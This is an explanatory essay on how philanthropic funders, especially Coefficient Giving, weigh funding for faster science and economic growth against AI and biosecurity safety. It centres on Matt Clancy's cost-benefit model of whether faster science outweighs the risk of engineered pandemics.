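# How philanthropic funders weigh faster technology against safety in AI and science

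## The two agendas and why one funder may hold both

Some philanthropic funders pay both to speed up science, technology and economic growth (the acceleration agenda) and to reduce the chance or harm of catastrophes from technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens (the safety agenda). These two agendas can work against each other. Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds both on a large scale. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to these and other causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

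### What each agenda pays for

The acceleration agenda draws on several overlapping movements. Progress studies, named in 2019, studies the causes of scientific and economic progress in order to speed it up. Abundance is a policy movement to remove legal and institutional barriers to building housing, energy, infrastructure and new technology. Metascience is the study of how people fund and do science, with the aim of making it more productive.

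In February 2025, the UK government's *Fellowships launched to explore how AI could change the way scientists drive new discoveries* announced £4.8 million for 23 metascience projects, including £1.8 million from Open Philanthropy. A team at the University of Bath is testing a two-stage form of peer review, and one in Sheffield is assessing whether language models can reliably review academic work. These projects are meant to help science indirectly, since a better way of choosing proposals would improve everything a science agency pays for afterwards. The government's metascience team also ran a separate trial in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals. This shortened the decision by about three months, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. It is harder to establish whether quicker decisions lead to better science.

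On the safety side, funders worry about AI systems that escape human control or help people do great harm, and about pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. These worries overlap. In a 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop biological weapons. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended a $3.43 million safety grant for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a programme of the nonprofit SecureBio, to expand its genetic sequencing and develop early warning systems for pandemics, which would give people more time to respond to an outbreak.

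### Why philanthropy claims a role in both

New ideas are a good example of what economists call a public good, because one person's use of an idea leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep others from using it. Once someone shows that penicillin treats infections, doctors everywhere can use that knowledge, and the discoverer gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose a line of research would return $5 to society for each dollar spent, but the company paying for it could capture only a tenth of that. The company would get back 50 cents on the dollar, so it wouldn't fund the research. Governments fund some of the research that companies don't, but ideas also cross borders, so each government has some reason to underspend. Open Philanthropy's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) cites an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that a dollar of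 research and development returns $14.40 to society.

Protection from a global catastrophe works the same way. If somebody prevents a pandemic, the whole world benefits, including people who paid nothing, and no company can charge them for it. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's chief executive and president, add in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* that such risks have no large constituency among voters, partly because they are unprecedented, and that competition gives AI companies a reason to cut corners. By the same reasoning, funders have little reason to fund improvements in AI capabilities, meaning what a system can do as distinct from how safely it does it. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make those improvements, so a donor's money would add little.

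The public-goods argument is good, but it shows only that markets spend too little on something, not that a foundation would spend well on it. The evidence is also weaker for safety grants than for research funding, because economists can at least estimate the return on past research, whereas nobody can observe a pandemic that a safety grant prevented.

### How funders judge what a grant adds

The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. An early AI safety grant shows why this is hard to estimate. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, invited proposals for research on keeing AI safe and beneficial, with about $6 million in funding from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise be turned down. Musk's contribution had a fixed cap, and he required the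 institute to spread it evenly over three years, which made it hard to use in full on shorter projects. Open Philanthropy therefore thought the extra projects were very unlikely to get money from the same call without its grant, but fairly likely that some would have found money elsewhere. To that extent, the grant added less new research than its size suggests. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it wanted the field's first formal call for proposals to succeed.

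Marginal return is the good that one more dollar would do, as opposed to the average good done per dollar so far. The $14.40 figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to the next grant. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns across its funds by moving money to where another dollar would do more good, until the difference disappears. In practice, it sets a cost-effectiveness bar, which is the minimum good per dollar it requires of a grant. It measures that good in multiples of the good done by giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year.

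Berger concedes in his letter that this method has a limit. Many of the grantmaker's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built an organisation, so comparing the opportunities already available would have missed them.

### Where the agendas conflict

Much knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. The classic statement of the problem comes from John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and was by 1955 a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. *Fortune* magazine had asked prominent people to imagine America in 1980, under the title "The Fabulous Future", and most of them were optimistic, as The Free Press recounts. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) instead described a crisis. He argued that industrial societies had for two centuries absorbed the strains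 of new technology by spreading them over more territory and larger political units, but that the effects now reached around the whole earth and there was no more room to spread them.

Von Neumann wrote of technological power that "its danger is intrinsic", and he did not blame particular inventions. Methods for releasing energy or controlling the climate can destroy for much the same reason that they help, and the more useful they could be, the more they may destabilise the world. The public-goods argument has a similar problem. An idea is valuable to everyone because nobody can keep it to themselves, which also makes a dangerous idea hard to contain.

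How worried one should be depends on what remains to be discovered. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, asks whether someone will eventually find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks this is likely if science continues under present institutions. He admits that people's answers rest heavily on intuitions from their own training, and suspects that economists have a weaker sense than physicists or chemists of what may remain undiscovered in the physical world.

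A grant can also do harm without producing anything dangerous, by making a danger arrive sooner. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a philanthropist who makes scientific institutions more effective, which brings forward the discovery that lets individuals engineer bioweapons. Suppose this ability would have arrived in 2035 and reliable defences in 2045, leaving ten dangerous years. If the grant brings the ability forward to 2033 but doesn't affect the AI research that the defences depend on, the dangerous period grows to twelve years. If both arrive two years earlier, it stays at ten. A funder therefore has to know whether the grant speeds up the defence as much as the threat, not just that science will eventually supply a defence.

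The competition for money is more ordinary, since Coefficient Giving still faces what Berger calls "zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds even as its budget grows. Money spent on pathogen sequencing, for example, is not available for housing reform.

Finally, safety rules delay useful work. Committees that review research on human subjects arose after serious ethical abuses, but Berger and Oehlsen complain that they now often hold up low-risk studies for months. They also complain that US environmental reviews, which date from 1970, obstruct even clean energy projects. A funder with both agendas may pay one group to loosen old rules and another to argue for new ones. Open Philanthropy anticipated some of this in 2015, when it listed "counterproductive regulation" among the risks of its AI safety grant, although it expected such work to make bad regulation less likely on balance. Governments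 can also regulate too little. In 2017 the United States lifted its ban on funding gain-of-function research, which can include experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and did not restore it until May 2025.

### Whether protection can get ahead of danger

One proposed solution is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down all of them. In the example above, that would mean bringing the defences forward from 2045 without changing the 2035 date. Defensive acceleration, which the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin promotes, is a version of this idea.

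Von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep useful and harmful technology apart for long. He observed that attempts to separate secret military science from open science had worked for perhaps five years. He thought a ban on a technology would need worldwide enforcement, which would be possible only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the technology so dangerous. He hoped instead for "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Clancy accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. If AI may transform society soon, a head start of several years for protective technology could be very valuable, and a funder can put money into something other than acceleration without banning anything. They disagree about how long the protection has to last. Von Neumann thought any separation would have to endure because he saw no cure for progress, while Clancy allows that better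 defences might arrive before the separation breaks down.

The first reason to think that the agendas also help each other comes from growth theory. As people get richer, an additional dollar of consumption adds less to their wellbeing, but staying alive remains as valuable as ever, so a richer society should choose to buy more safety. Clancy describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, but faster growth can lower the total risk because society sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on protection. The supporting evidence is correlational. It includes the steep rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental regulation, and these are often the costs that the abundance movement wants to cut.

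The same technology can serve both agendas. Berger and Oehlsen, who argue that progress and safety can reinforce each other, point out that cheap high-throughput sequencing machines made it practical to look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater. They also cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where poor safety practice led to a public backlash that held back American nuclear power for decades. That example supports spending on safety before an accident. Since they also think nuclear regulation has gone too far, it is equally a reason to worry about how a frightened public reacts after one.

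### How the money arrived

The first large gifts for AI safety came sixty years after von Neumann's essay. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter that many leading AI researchers signed. Musk then promised $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the first awards, including Open Philanthropy's share, at about $7 million for 37 teams. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and the institute, compared advanced AI to a rocket, which needs acceleration first and steering once it picks up speed.

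Progress studies got its name in July 2019, in an article for *The Atlantic* by Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen. They complained that no broad intellectual movement was trying to understand progress or speed it up (*We need a new science of progress*, 2019, an extract on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). Many academics replied, with some indignation, that they had been studying it all along. The economist Coyle (2019) reported the quarrel but said many crucial questions about economic progress remained unanswered.

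The movement and the worry about it developed among some of the same people. Collison calls the article partly a sequel to one he wrote with Nielsen, who in those years was beginning to doubt whether he should work on AI, or even on science. Collison's list of responses to the article includes a newsletter by Matt Clancy, who later built the model of science's dangers and went on to lead Open Philanthropy's Abundance & Growth Fund.

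That fund opened in March 2025 with at least $120 million to spend over three years. Good Ventures committed half, and Collison was among the other donors. This was a large increase for Open Philanthropy, which had previously given almost $27 million for housing reform since 2015 and over $20 million for faster innovation since 2021. The fund is still much smaller than Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that relies partly on best guesses, puts those grants at about $400 million in 2025 alone, against roughly $40 million a year for the fund. More recently, Coefficient Giving has put one managing director, Caleb Watney, over both the fund and its work on US AI policy.

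Eight cases show funders dealing with these conflicts in practice, and each answers a different question:

- Does faster science do more good than harm once the risk of engineered pandemics enters the calculation? Clancy's cost-benefit model tries to settle this with numbers.
- How should a funder that believes in both agendas divide its money? Coefficient Giving has had to decide.
- Can one organisation argue credibly for faster progress and for safe AI? Some policy groups take money for both.
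- When should funders refuse to pay for a line of research at all? The case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life.
- Can a donor escape the conflict by funding only technologies that protect? Buterin's defensive acceleration is the test.
- What if a safety grant ends up improving AI capabilities? Some early grants for safe AI helped to build the companies now at the frontier.
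- Can donors judge AI companies fairly when their own wealth comes from them? Much of the new money for safety raises this problem.
- What can a foundation do about AI's dangers when it owns about a quarter of an AI company? The OpenAI Foundation pays both for cures and for resilience against AI's harms.

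## A calculation of whether faster science does more good than harm

When Matt Clancy joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022 to run its grants for innovation policy, some people there worried that the programme might do harm. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose podcast interviewed him in 2024, that this frustrated him at first, because economists who study innovation mostly assume that science is good for people. But the concern applied to his grants in particular. A funder can ask whether a single vaccine project is dangerous, whereas better peer review or easier immigration for scientists speeds up every field at once, including any that turns out to be dangerous.

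Clancy built an economic model to find out whether faster science does more good than harm. If it turned out to be harmful on balance, Open Philanthropy could have moved the money to something unrelated, such as farm animal welfare, or paid for work on which science to pursue instead of how fast to pursue it. It would not have tried to obstruct research. Clancy ran the programme in question, so he was not neutral, but he published the model's break-even points so that readers who reject his forecasts can substitute their own.

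### A year of science or a year's delay

The model compares a world where science carries on as usual with one where it stops everywhere for a year and then resumes. The hypothetical pause is a way to measure what one extra year of progress adds, which is roughly what a reform would add if it made science 10% faster for a decade. Clancy took the idea from Jones and Summers, who had asked what society would lose by stopping all research and development for a year.

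A pause eventually leaves people slightly poorer and less healthy than they would have been, but it delays what Clancy calls the time of perils, when advances in biology let small groups or even individuals engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones. Such work has so far required skills people mostly learn through laboratory training, and Clancy expects AI to lower that barrier. In his model the perils begin around 2038 and last until something transforms the world, so a one-year delay means one less year of danger.

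He simplifies the comparison by considering a person alive on the day before the perils begin, whose extra annual chance of dying in an engineered pandemic is *d*. An earlier pause would have spared this person one year of that risk, but it would also have deprived them of a year of progress, which raises their remaining lifetime wellbeing by a proportion *x* through higher income and *y* through better health. The person should be indifferent to the pause when *d* = *x* + *y*.

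Clancy counts a healthy year of life today as 2 units of wellbeing and assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. He estimates that a year of science makes incomes 0.25% higher in every later year. That adds about 0.0025 units a year, so *x* is 0.0025 divided by 2, or 0.125%. He estimates that a year of science adds 0.19 years to an average life of 72.8 years, so *y* is about 0.26%. The break-even risk is therefore about 0.39% a year. If the perils would kill a larger share of people than that each year, this person would want the pause.

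### Putting the full model together

The income estimate starts from US growth of about 2% a year per person, half of which Clancy attributes to new technology. About a quarter of US patents cite a scientific article directly, and because these patents are worth more than average, he credits them with 30% of the value of technological progress. He assumes that a year without science would cut progress by half on these inventions and by a fifth on those that depend on science indirectly, which make up another 50% of the total. Together, these cuts would lower growth from technology by a quarter, from 1% to 0.75%, for one year. He admits that some of these shares are a bit arbitrary. For health, he assumes that science causes 56% of the gains in life expectancy, 50% directly and the rest by raising incomes. He told 80,000 Hours that he would be very surprised if the true effects were more than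 twice or less than half his estimates.

Clancy also has to decide how much the future counts in the full model. He sees no moral reason to care less about later generations, but he doubts that anybody can predict how today's science policy will affect them. He therefore assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, and the rest covers other breaks in economic history and extinction from causes other than AI. The assumption works like a 2% discount rate, so a benefit that arrives in 50 years counts for 36% of its full value and one that arrives in 200 years for less than 2%. Clancy concedes that a transformation every 50 years is more frequent than history would suggest, but he expects the future to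 be stranger than the recent past.

His main equation gives the difference in total wellbeing between the two worlds. With simpler letters for some of his symbols, it is:

V(science) − V(pause) = −d·n·Δ + N·(G − g)·M/(1 − d) + N·U·[L − M/(1 − d)] + N·G·[L² − M²/(1 − d)]

- The peril term, −d·n·Δ, is always a loss. Here n is the number of people alive today, and Δ is the wellbeing each can expect between the start of the perils and the arrival of science's benefits.
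- The income term, N·(G − g)·M/(1 − d), is always a gain. N is the number of people expected to be alive when the benefits arrive, G is normal growth of 1%, g is the slower growth of 0.75%, and M is the number of future years of life per person if science pauses.
- The health term, N·U·[L − M/(1 − d)], can go either way. U is a person's yearly wellbeing when the benefits arrive, and L is the number of future years of life per person if science continues. Dividing M by 1 − d credits the pause with one less year of danger.
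- The last term, N·G·[L² − M²/(1 − d)], reflects the fact that years of life gained or lost later fall in a richer world.

The calculation includes a peril term because dangers spread faster than benefits. A new medicine can take decades to reach most of the world, but a virus engineered in a rich country would soon spread to other countries.

### Forecasts of engineered pandemics

The result depends heavily on *d*, a risk from technology that does not exist yet. Clancy took it from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About 170 people made forecasts on 59 questions about threats to humanity. Half were superforecasters, who had good records in short-term forecasting contests, and half were specialists in the subjects concerned. They made forecasts alone, discussed them first with people of their own type and then in mixed groups,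 and finally saw other groups' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Such prizes do not work for questions about 2100, so they also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. The table gives the final median forecasts of the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

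| Type of pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Both groups expected the yearly risk from engineered pathogens to be higher between 2030 and 2050 than before, which fits the idea of a time of perils. Clancy acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because the changes are small compared with the spread of opinion and only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity.

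Clancy makes several more assumptions to get from these forecasts to *d*. He adjusts for the possibility that some people give engineered pandemics a low probability only because they expect transformative AI to come first. He also assumes that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of people would kill 2% on average, and that a worse one short of extinction would kill 20%. The superforecasters' answers imply that the perils add 0.0021 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of death, and the biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385, about 18 times as much. *The Economist* estimated that covid-19 caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2021, or roughly 0.1% of humanity. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to one extra pandemic of that size every 48 years, and the experts' figure to one every two and a half years.

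The groups differed much more on extinction. The experts' answers imply a yearly risk of 1 in 4,375 once the perils begin, about 140 times the superforecasters' 1 in 625,000. These numbers come from questions that the organisers added at the end, which participants had debated less than the main ones.

### What the model finds without extinction

Clancy converts the result into multiples of Open Philanthropy's usual benchmark, a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The table shows the value of each dollar spent on science in a simple version of the May 2024 model, in which a year of lost medical progress permanently slows population growth.

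| Term of the equation | No perils | Superforecasters (*d* = 0.0021%) | Biosecurity experts (*d* = 0.0385%) | Break-even (*d* = 0.1545%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peril | 0 | −2 | −33 | −127 |
| Income | 68 | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| Health | 175 | 173 | 135 | 34 |
| Health and income combined | 88 | 88 | 73 | 37 |
| Total | 331 | 326 | 239 | 0 |

He prefers a version with more realistic health effects, in which medical gains get harder to find and the population eventually stops growing. The return is then 69 times the benchmark before any allowance for the perils, 68 times using the superforecasters' figures, and about 50 times using the experts'.

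Readers can check Clancy's figure of 68 by hand. The published figures imply that a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present wellbeing. With 8 billion people at 2 units a year each, that is about 485 million units. The world spends roughly $360 billion a year on science, so each dollar produces about 0.00135 units. A dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 produces 1/50,000 of a unit, or 0.00002. Dividing the first by the second gives 67, which matches the 68 apart from rounding.

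The break-even risk is about 0.15% a year in the simple version and 0.13% in the realistic one. To reach it, engineered pandemics would have to kill a larger share of humanity every year than covid-19 did in 2021. The break-even risk is more than three times the experts' forecast and about 60 times the superforecasters', so the conclusion does not depend on which group is right. I would not read much into the exact returns, but the forecasts are far enough below the break-even that fairly large errors in either would not change the conclusion.

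A return of 70 is still far below the bar of about 2,100 that Coefficient Giving sets for its grants, so the model does not support simply giving money to science. Clancy's case for his programme is that its grants could make other research spending more effective. If $1 billion a year made the world's scientific spending 10% more effective, it would be equivalent to adding $36 billion of research, worth about $2.5 trillion at $70 per dollar. He made up the 10% for illustration. The case for metascience therefore depends on how much a grant can improve scientific institutions, which the model does not estimate.

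### Why the first version was more favourable

The first version gave much higher returns than the later one. Clancy's *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* (2024), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the preferred return at 220 times the benchmark and the break-even risk at between 0.2% and 0.5% a year. On the experts' forecasts, the risk of extinction could outweigh the benefits of science only if the future was worth more than 400 years of present welfare, compared with about 100 years in the May 2024 version.

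Clancy first assumed that both the benefits and the perils would arrive after 20 years. He then added the time inventions take to spread from the countries where they originate to the rest of the world. At a 2% discount rate, each extra decade of waiting reduces the value of a benefit by about 18%. The change also created a period when people face the new danger but don't yet enjoy the matching gains, which the peril term measures. Because the benefits shrank, a smaller risk was enough to cancel them out.

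One correction to the timing changed the results a lot, which is a reason to treat all the returns as rough. Science still comes out well ahead if extinction is left out, but the margin over the experts' forecast fell from at least five times to less than four.

### How extinction changes the answer

The difficulty of predicting the future is a poor reason to discount the harm of extinction. Nobody knows whether a reform of peer review will help people in a thousand years, but if humanity dies out, it will certainly still be extinct then. Clancy therefore adds a separate penalty to the model, roughly the yearly chance of extinction during the perils multiplied by the value of everything that would come after the present era.

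He calculates how large that value would have to be to make the pause worthwhile, without estimating the value itself. On the experts' forecasts, a year of science is worth about eight days of the world's present wellbeing. A 1 in 4,375 chance of losing 95 years of that wellbeing is an expected loss of the same eight days. So anyone who accepts the experts' figures and thinks the future is worth more than about 95 years of present wellbeing should prefer the pause. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 years. With the simple treatment of health, the thresholds rise to 472 years on the experts' figures and about 91,000 years on the superforecasters'.

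Each of these years represents a year of welfare at today's level, so a richer or larger population would reach them sooner. If people were ten times as rich as today, each calendar year would count as about 2.2 of these years. Clancy mentions that the economist Tyler Cowen once said he expects some 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view would take the experts' estimate of extinction risk seriously but could probably disregard the superforecasters' estimate.

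### The dispute over discounting

A commenter on the forum objected that a constant discount rate leads to absurd conclusions. People 10,000 years ago who reasoned this way should have accepted a slightly better meal in exchange for modern civilisation never existing. Others replied that the rate represents ignorance about the future, and that nobody 10,000 years ago could have made such a trade knowingly. The critic accepted discounting for short periods but suggested that the rate should fall over time, perhaps from 1% for the next few years to 0.1% for the next few centuries and lower after that. Uncertainty about the distant future probably levels off, since there is little reason to expect the year 1,000,010 to be much less predictable than the year 1,000,000.

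For ordinary benefits and harms, the objection has limited force. A lower discount rate would make the lasting gains from science count for more, and Clancy chose 2% partly because it strengthens the case for a pause. His thresholds for extinction can be stated without discounting, but he also works out which discount rates would produce them. If life carried on with a steady population and 1% growth, a rate of 1.4% would make the future worth 95 years of present welfare. US government guidance from 2023 recommended 1.1% for effects in the very long run, and an earlier Open Philanthropy report used 0.2%. Ordinary discount rates therefore favour a pause on the experts' forecasts, but the rate would have to be about 0.05% or lower to favour one on the superforecasters' forecasts.

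The same critic had a stronger argument about the size of the future. If humanity settles other planets, the population could grow to hundreds or thousands of times its present size, and a threshold of even 100,000 years would be easy to pass. Clancy gives a more extreme version of this point in his report, where even at the superforecasters' level of risk, a one in a trillion chance of a civilisation that spans the galaxy for billions of years would outweigh the benefits of science. He cannot refute this within the model, but he distrusts models that extrapolate so far from experience, and he treats his own more as a thought experiment than a prediction. This seems to me a reasonable way to make decisions, but it means that the model does not settle the question for people who put great weight on the very long run.

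### Whether the forecasts are too low

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, for three reasons. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to expect less danger, which may mean that they understood the arguments better. The people most worried about AI also seem to be more pessimistic in general. The most concerned third put the chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, at 0.14%, against 0.01% for the least concerned third, although worry about AI should have no bearing on such events. Finally, people inclined to worry may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe, whereas superforecasters get regular feedback that should correct a bias in either direction.

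His last reason is track record, of which there is very little. In a 2014 study led by Gary Ackerman, biosecurity experts and futurists forecast biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their lowest estimates added up to 1.23 attacks and their middle estimates to 2.75, and apparently one attack took place. If there had been two, the middle estimates would have been about as accurate as the lowest. In another study, on the effects of economic development programmes, superforecasters and academics had similarly accurate best guesses, but the superforecasters were better at judging how uncertain they should be. Neither study tests whether anyone can foresee an unprecedented disaster. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Clancy for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that superforecasters may do well because they predict the kinds of events that have happened recently, which is little help with very rare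 ones.

The tournament also took place before much of the evidence on what AI could teach an attacker. Clancy cites a 2023 working paper by Soice and colleagues, who showed that a language model could tutor someone trying to develop a bioweapon, although critics noted that they had not compared it with an ordinary web search. Readers who now think the danger is nearer or greater can test those assumptions in Clancy's model. If the perils began next year instead of in 15 years, the return in the simple version would fall only from 239 to 227 on the experts' figures. A higher death rate matters more, but if extinction is not a possibility, the rate would have to be over three times the experts' figure to cancel the benefits.

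It also matters why the danger has grown. If the knowledge needed to build a dangerous virus is already in published papers, and AI will soon be able to guide people through it, slowing down academic biology would not delay the perils. Clancy considers this case about as likely as not. In it, science has a positive return at every level of risk short of certain death, because people lose its benefits and gain no safety by pausing. So evidence that AI makes biological weapons easier to build is a strong argument for spending on defence, but it is an argument against faster science only if new discoveries could make the danger worse still.

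The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, obtained three expert evaluations of the report. The package includes a replication, an assessment of the economic and biological parameters, suggested robustness checks and detailed replies from Clancy.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the risk from AI, which participants in the tournament rated higher than the risk from engineered pathogens. Clancy left it out because progress in AI comes mostly from companies rather than the academic institutions his grants affect, while basic advances in biology still come mainly from universities. Another forum commenter liked his conclusion but worried that a side effect on AI could outweigh everything the model counts.

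I think Clancy's defence is good for many of his grants and weaker for others. A trial of peer review in a biology agency will probably do little for AI companies, but skilled immigration, which Clancy also counts as science policy, could bring them researchers. Science funding could also advance AI indirectly. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that large language models became possible because demand for video games led to cheap chips that process many things in parallel, and because people put vast amounts of text online for other reasons. The model's favourable result therefore applies only to biology, and a funder would need a separate argument to extend it to AI.

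The model also leaves out harms to animals and some benefits, such as the value of knowledge for its own sake. One reader of the forum post suggested that the result could change substantially if the model included how technology has helped factory farming grow.

### Whether faster growth can reduce the danger

In Clancy's main model, science can start the perils but cannot end them. In two models from growth theory, one by the economist Chad Jones (2016) and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), inventors can choose to work on technology that protects lives instead of ordinary technology. As people grow richer in these models, inventive effort shifts towards safety, and the shift is larger when the value of extra consumption falls faster. Consistent with this, Jones found that health's share of both research and total spending has risen.

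Jones's more sophisticated model and Aschenbrenner's model differ on whether growth is itself dangerous. In Jones's model, growth isn't dangerous, but it competes with safety for the same researchers, so a rich society may choose to grow more slowly. Growth is dangerous in Aschenbrenner's model, but faster growth can still lower the total risk by shortening the period when society is rich enough to endanger itself but can't yet afford adequate protection.

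Clancy gave 80,000 Hours an example to illustrate the argument. Suppose that dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a reliable cure in 30, leaving 20 years of danger. If science moved twice as fast, the danger would arrive in 5 years and the cure in 15, leaving only 10 years of danger. Faster science would then reduce both the chance of extinction and the number of ordinary deaths, reversing the most worrying result of his main model.

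The argument works only if protection comes from the same science as the danger. There is some reason to expect this, because research shifts toward new threats. After covid-19 appeared, about one in twenty new scientific papers concerned it, and US funding for infectious disease research had earlier risen sharply after AIDS arrived and again when people feared bioterrorism. But more research may not bring protection quickly. AIDS took a long time to bring under control, and the mRNA vaccines against covid-19 drew on decades of earlier work. If the best protection is a stockpile of masks and a good monitoring system, which need money and time more than new discoveries, it would be better for the danger to come later.

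Better science might also make each year of the perils less dangerous. Clancy tested this by assuming that an extra year of science reduces the new risks by 0.26%, about as much as it reduces ordinary mortality. Using the experts' figures, this raises the value of science by only 6%. Because an extra year of science also starts the perils a year earlier, it would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2% to lower the total risk of extinction. That is several times what medicine normally achieves in a year. Clancy estimates a roughly 50% chance that faster science would shorten the perils enough to help.

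### Pursuing both separately

Clancy estimates about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He gets this by multiplying three judgements: a 25% chance that the experts are right about the danger, a 50% chance that science policy can still affect its arrival, and a 50% chance that faster science would fail to bring safety sooner.

Clancy acknowledges that a small chance of a very large loss can still outweigh the benefits of faster science. On his odds, and ignoring the possibility that faster science prevents an extinction, the expected loss would exceed the expected benefit if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. Many people who worry about extinction would value the future much more highly than that. Clancy chooses not to finish the calculation, for the same reason that he distrusts long extrapolations.

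Clancy concludes that a funder can support faster science and pay separately to reduce the risks from new technology. This follows economists' general advice to use a separate policy for each problem. He compares the situation to climate change, where a government can cut taxes to promote growth and also subsidise renewable energy. Slowing the whole economy would be a costly way to reduce emissions. His advice assumes there are good ways to spend money on both faster science and safety, which he believes but did not study in the report.

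Open Philanthropy's innovation programme adopted much of this. While Clancy was working on the model, he assumed by default that a grant might be harmful and favoured social science research, which few people expect to be misused. Afterwards he assumed by default that faster science was good, but began to consult the biosecurity team about possible dangers and to look for grants that would reduce technological risk. Not all his colleagues came to share his confidence in faster science alone, but he said most now thought it was good on balance when combined with some work on its risks.

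Clancy advises pursuing the two goals separately and in parallel, with more weight on acceleration, and in most cases not worrying much about how they interact. He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually clear, such as gain-of-function research.

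## How Coefficient Giving divides its money between progress and safety

Coefficient Giving mostly follows Clancy's advice to pursue faster science and lower risk separately. One fund works on growth, and other teams work on AI and biosecurity. It departs from his advice in its metascience grants, where about a fifth of the money goes to work that should also help with biosecurity.

### The argument for funding both

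Berger and Oehlsen explained the policy in their 2025 essay "Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety". They begin with an idea from Jason Crawford, a prominent advocate of progress studies. He counts safety as one of the ways a technology can improve, along with speed, cost and power. Much of the progress in self-driving cars, for example, has consisted of making them safer.

The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to divide money between speed and safety. An engineer with a limited budget may still have to choose between a faster car and a safer one, even if both would be progress.

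Berger and Oehlsen also argue that a large enough catastrophe could end progress altogether. They add that people adopt a technology sooner if they trust it, so companies that neglect safety may end up slowing their own industry. They conclude that even someone who only wants more powerful technology should want society to spend a good deal on preventing extreme risks.

They admit that four tensions remain:

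- People can worry too much about safety, as with vaccines and genetically modified crops, or too little.
- Rules that people made for good reasons can become outdated.
- Competition gives companies a reason to skimp on safety. AI companies, for example, underinvest in protecting their systems from theft by foreign governments, because the work takes up researchers' time.
- Nobody knows in advance what research will uncover. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons.

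The point about competition is more a reason to fund safety than a conflict between the progress and safety agendas. The last point is the most serious for a funder of science, because better management can't remove the problem.

### How well the examples support the argument

Berger and Oehlsen's main evidence that poor safety holds a technology back is Three Mile Island. They overstate the effect when they write that no new nuclear plants came online for 30 years after the accident, since dozens of American reactors already under construction started up in the 1980s and 1990s. New projects did stop, but utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident made this worse, but it is hard to know how much of the decline better safety practice would have prevented. The accident also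 released little radiation. If the public reacts that strongly to a small release, making a technology safe may not be enough to keep people's trust.

Berger and Oehlsen give the example of ethics boards that delay low-risk studies, but they don't estimate how much harm the delays do or how much abuse the boards still prevent. The example shows that a well-meant rule can do harm, but not that the boards do more harm than good. It is also a warning for people who campaign for AI rules, because the founders of the review boards didn't intend to delay harmless surveys.

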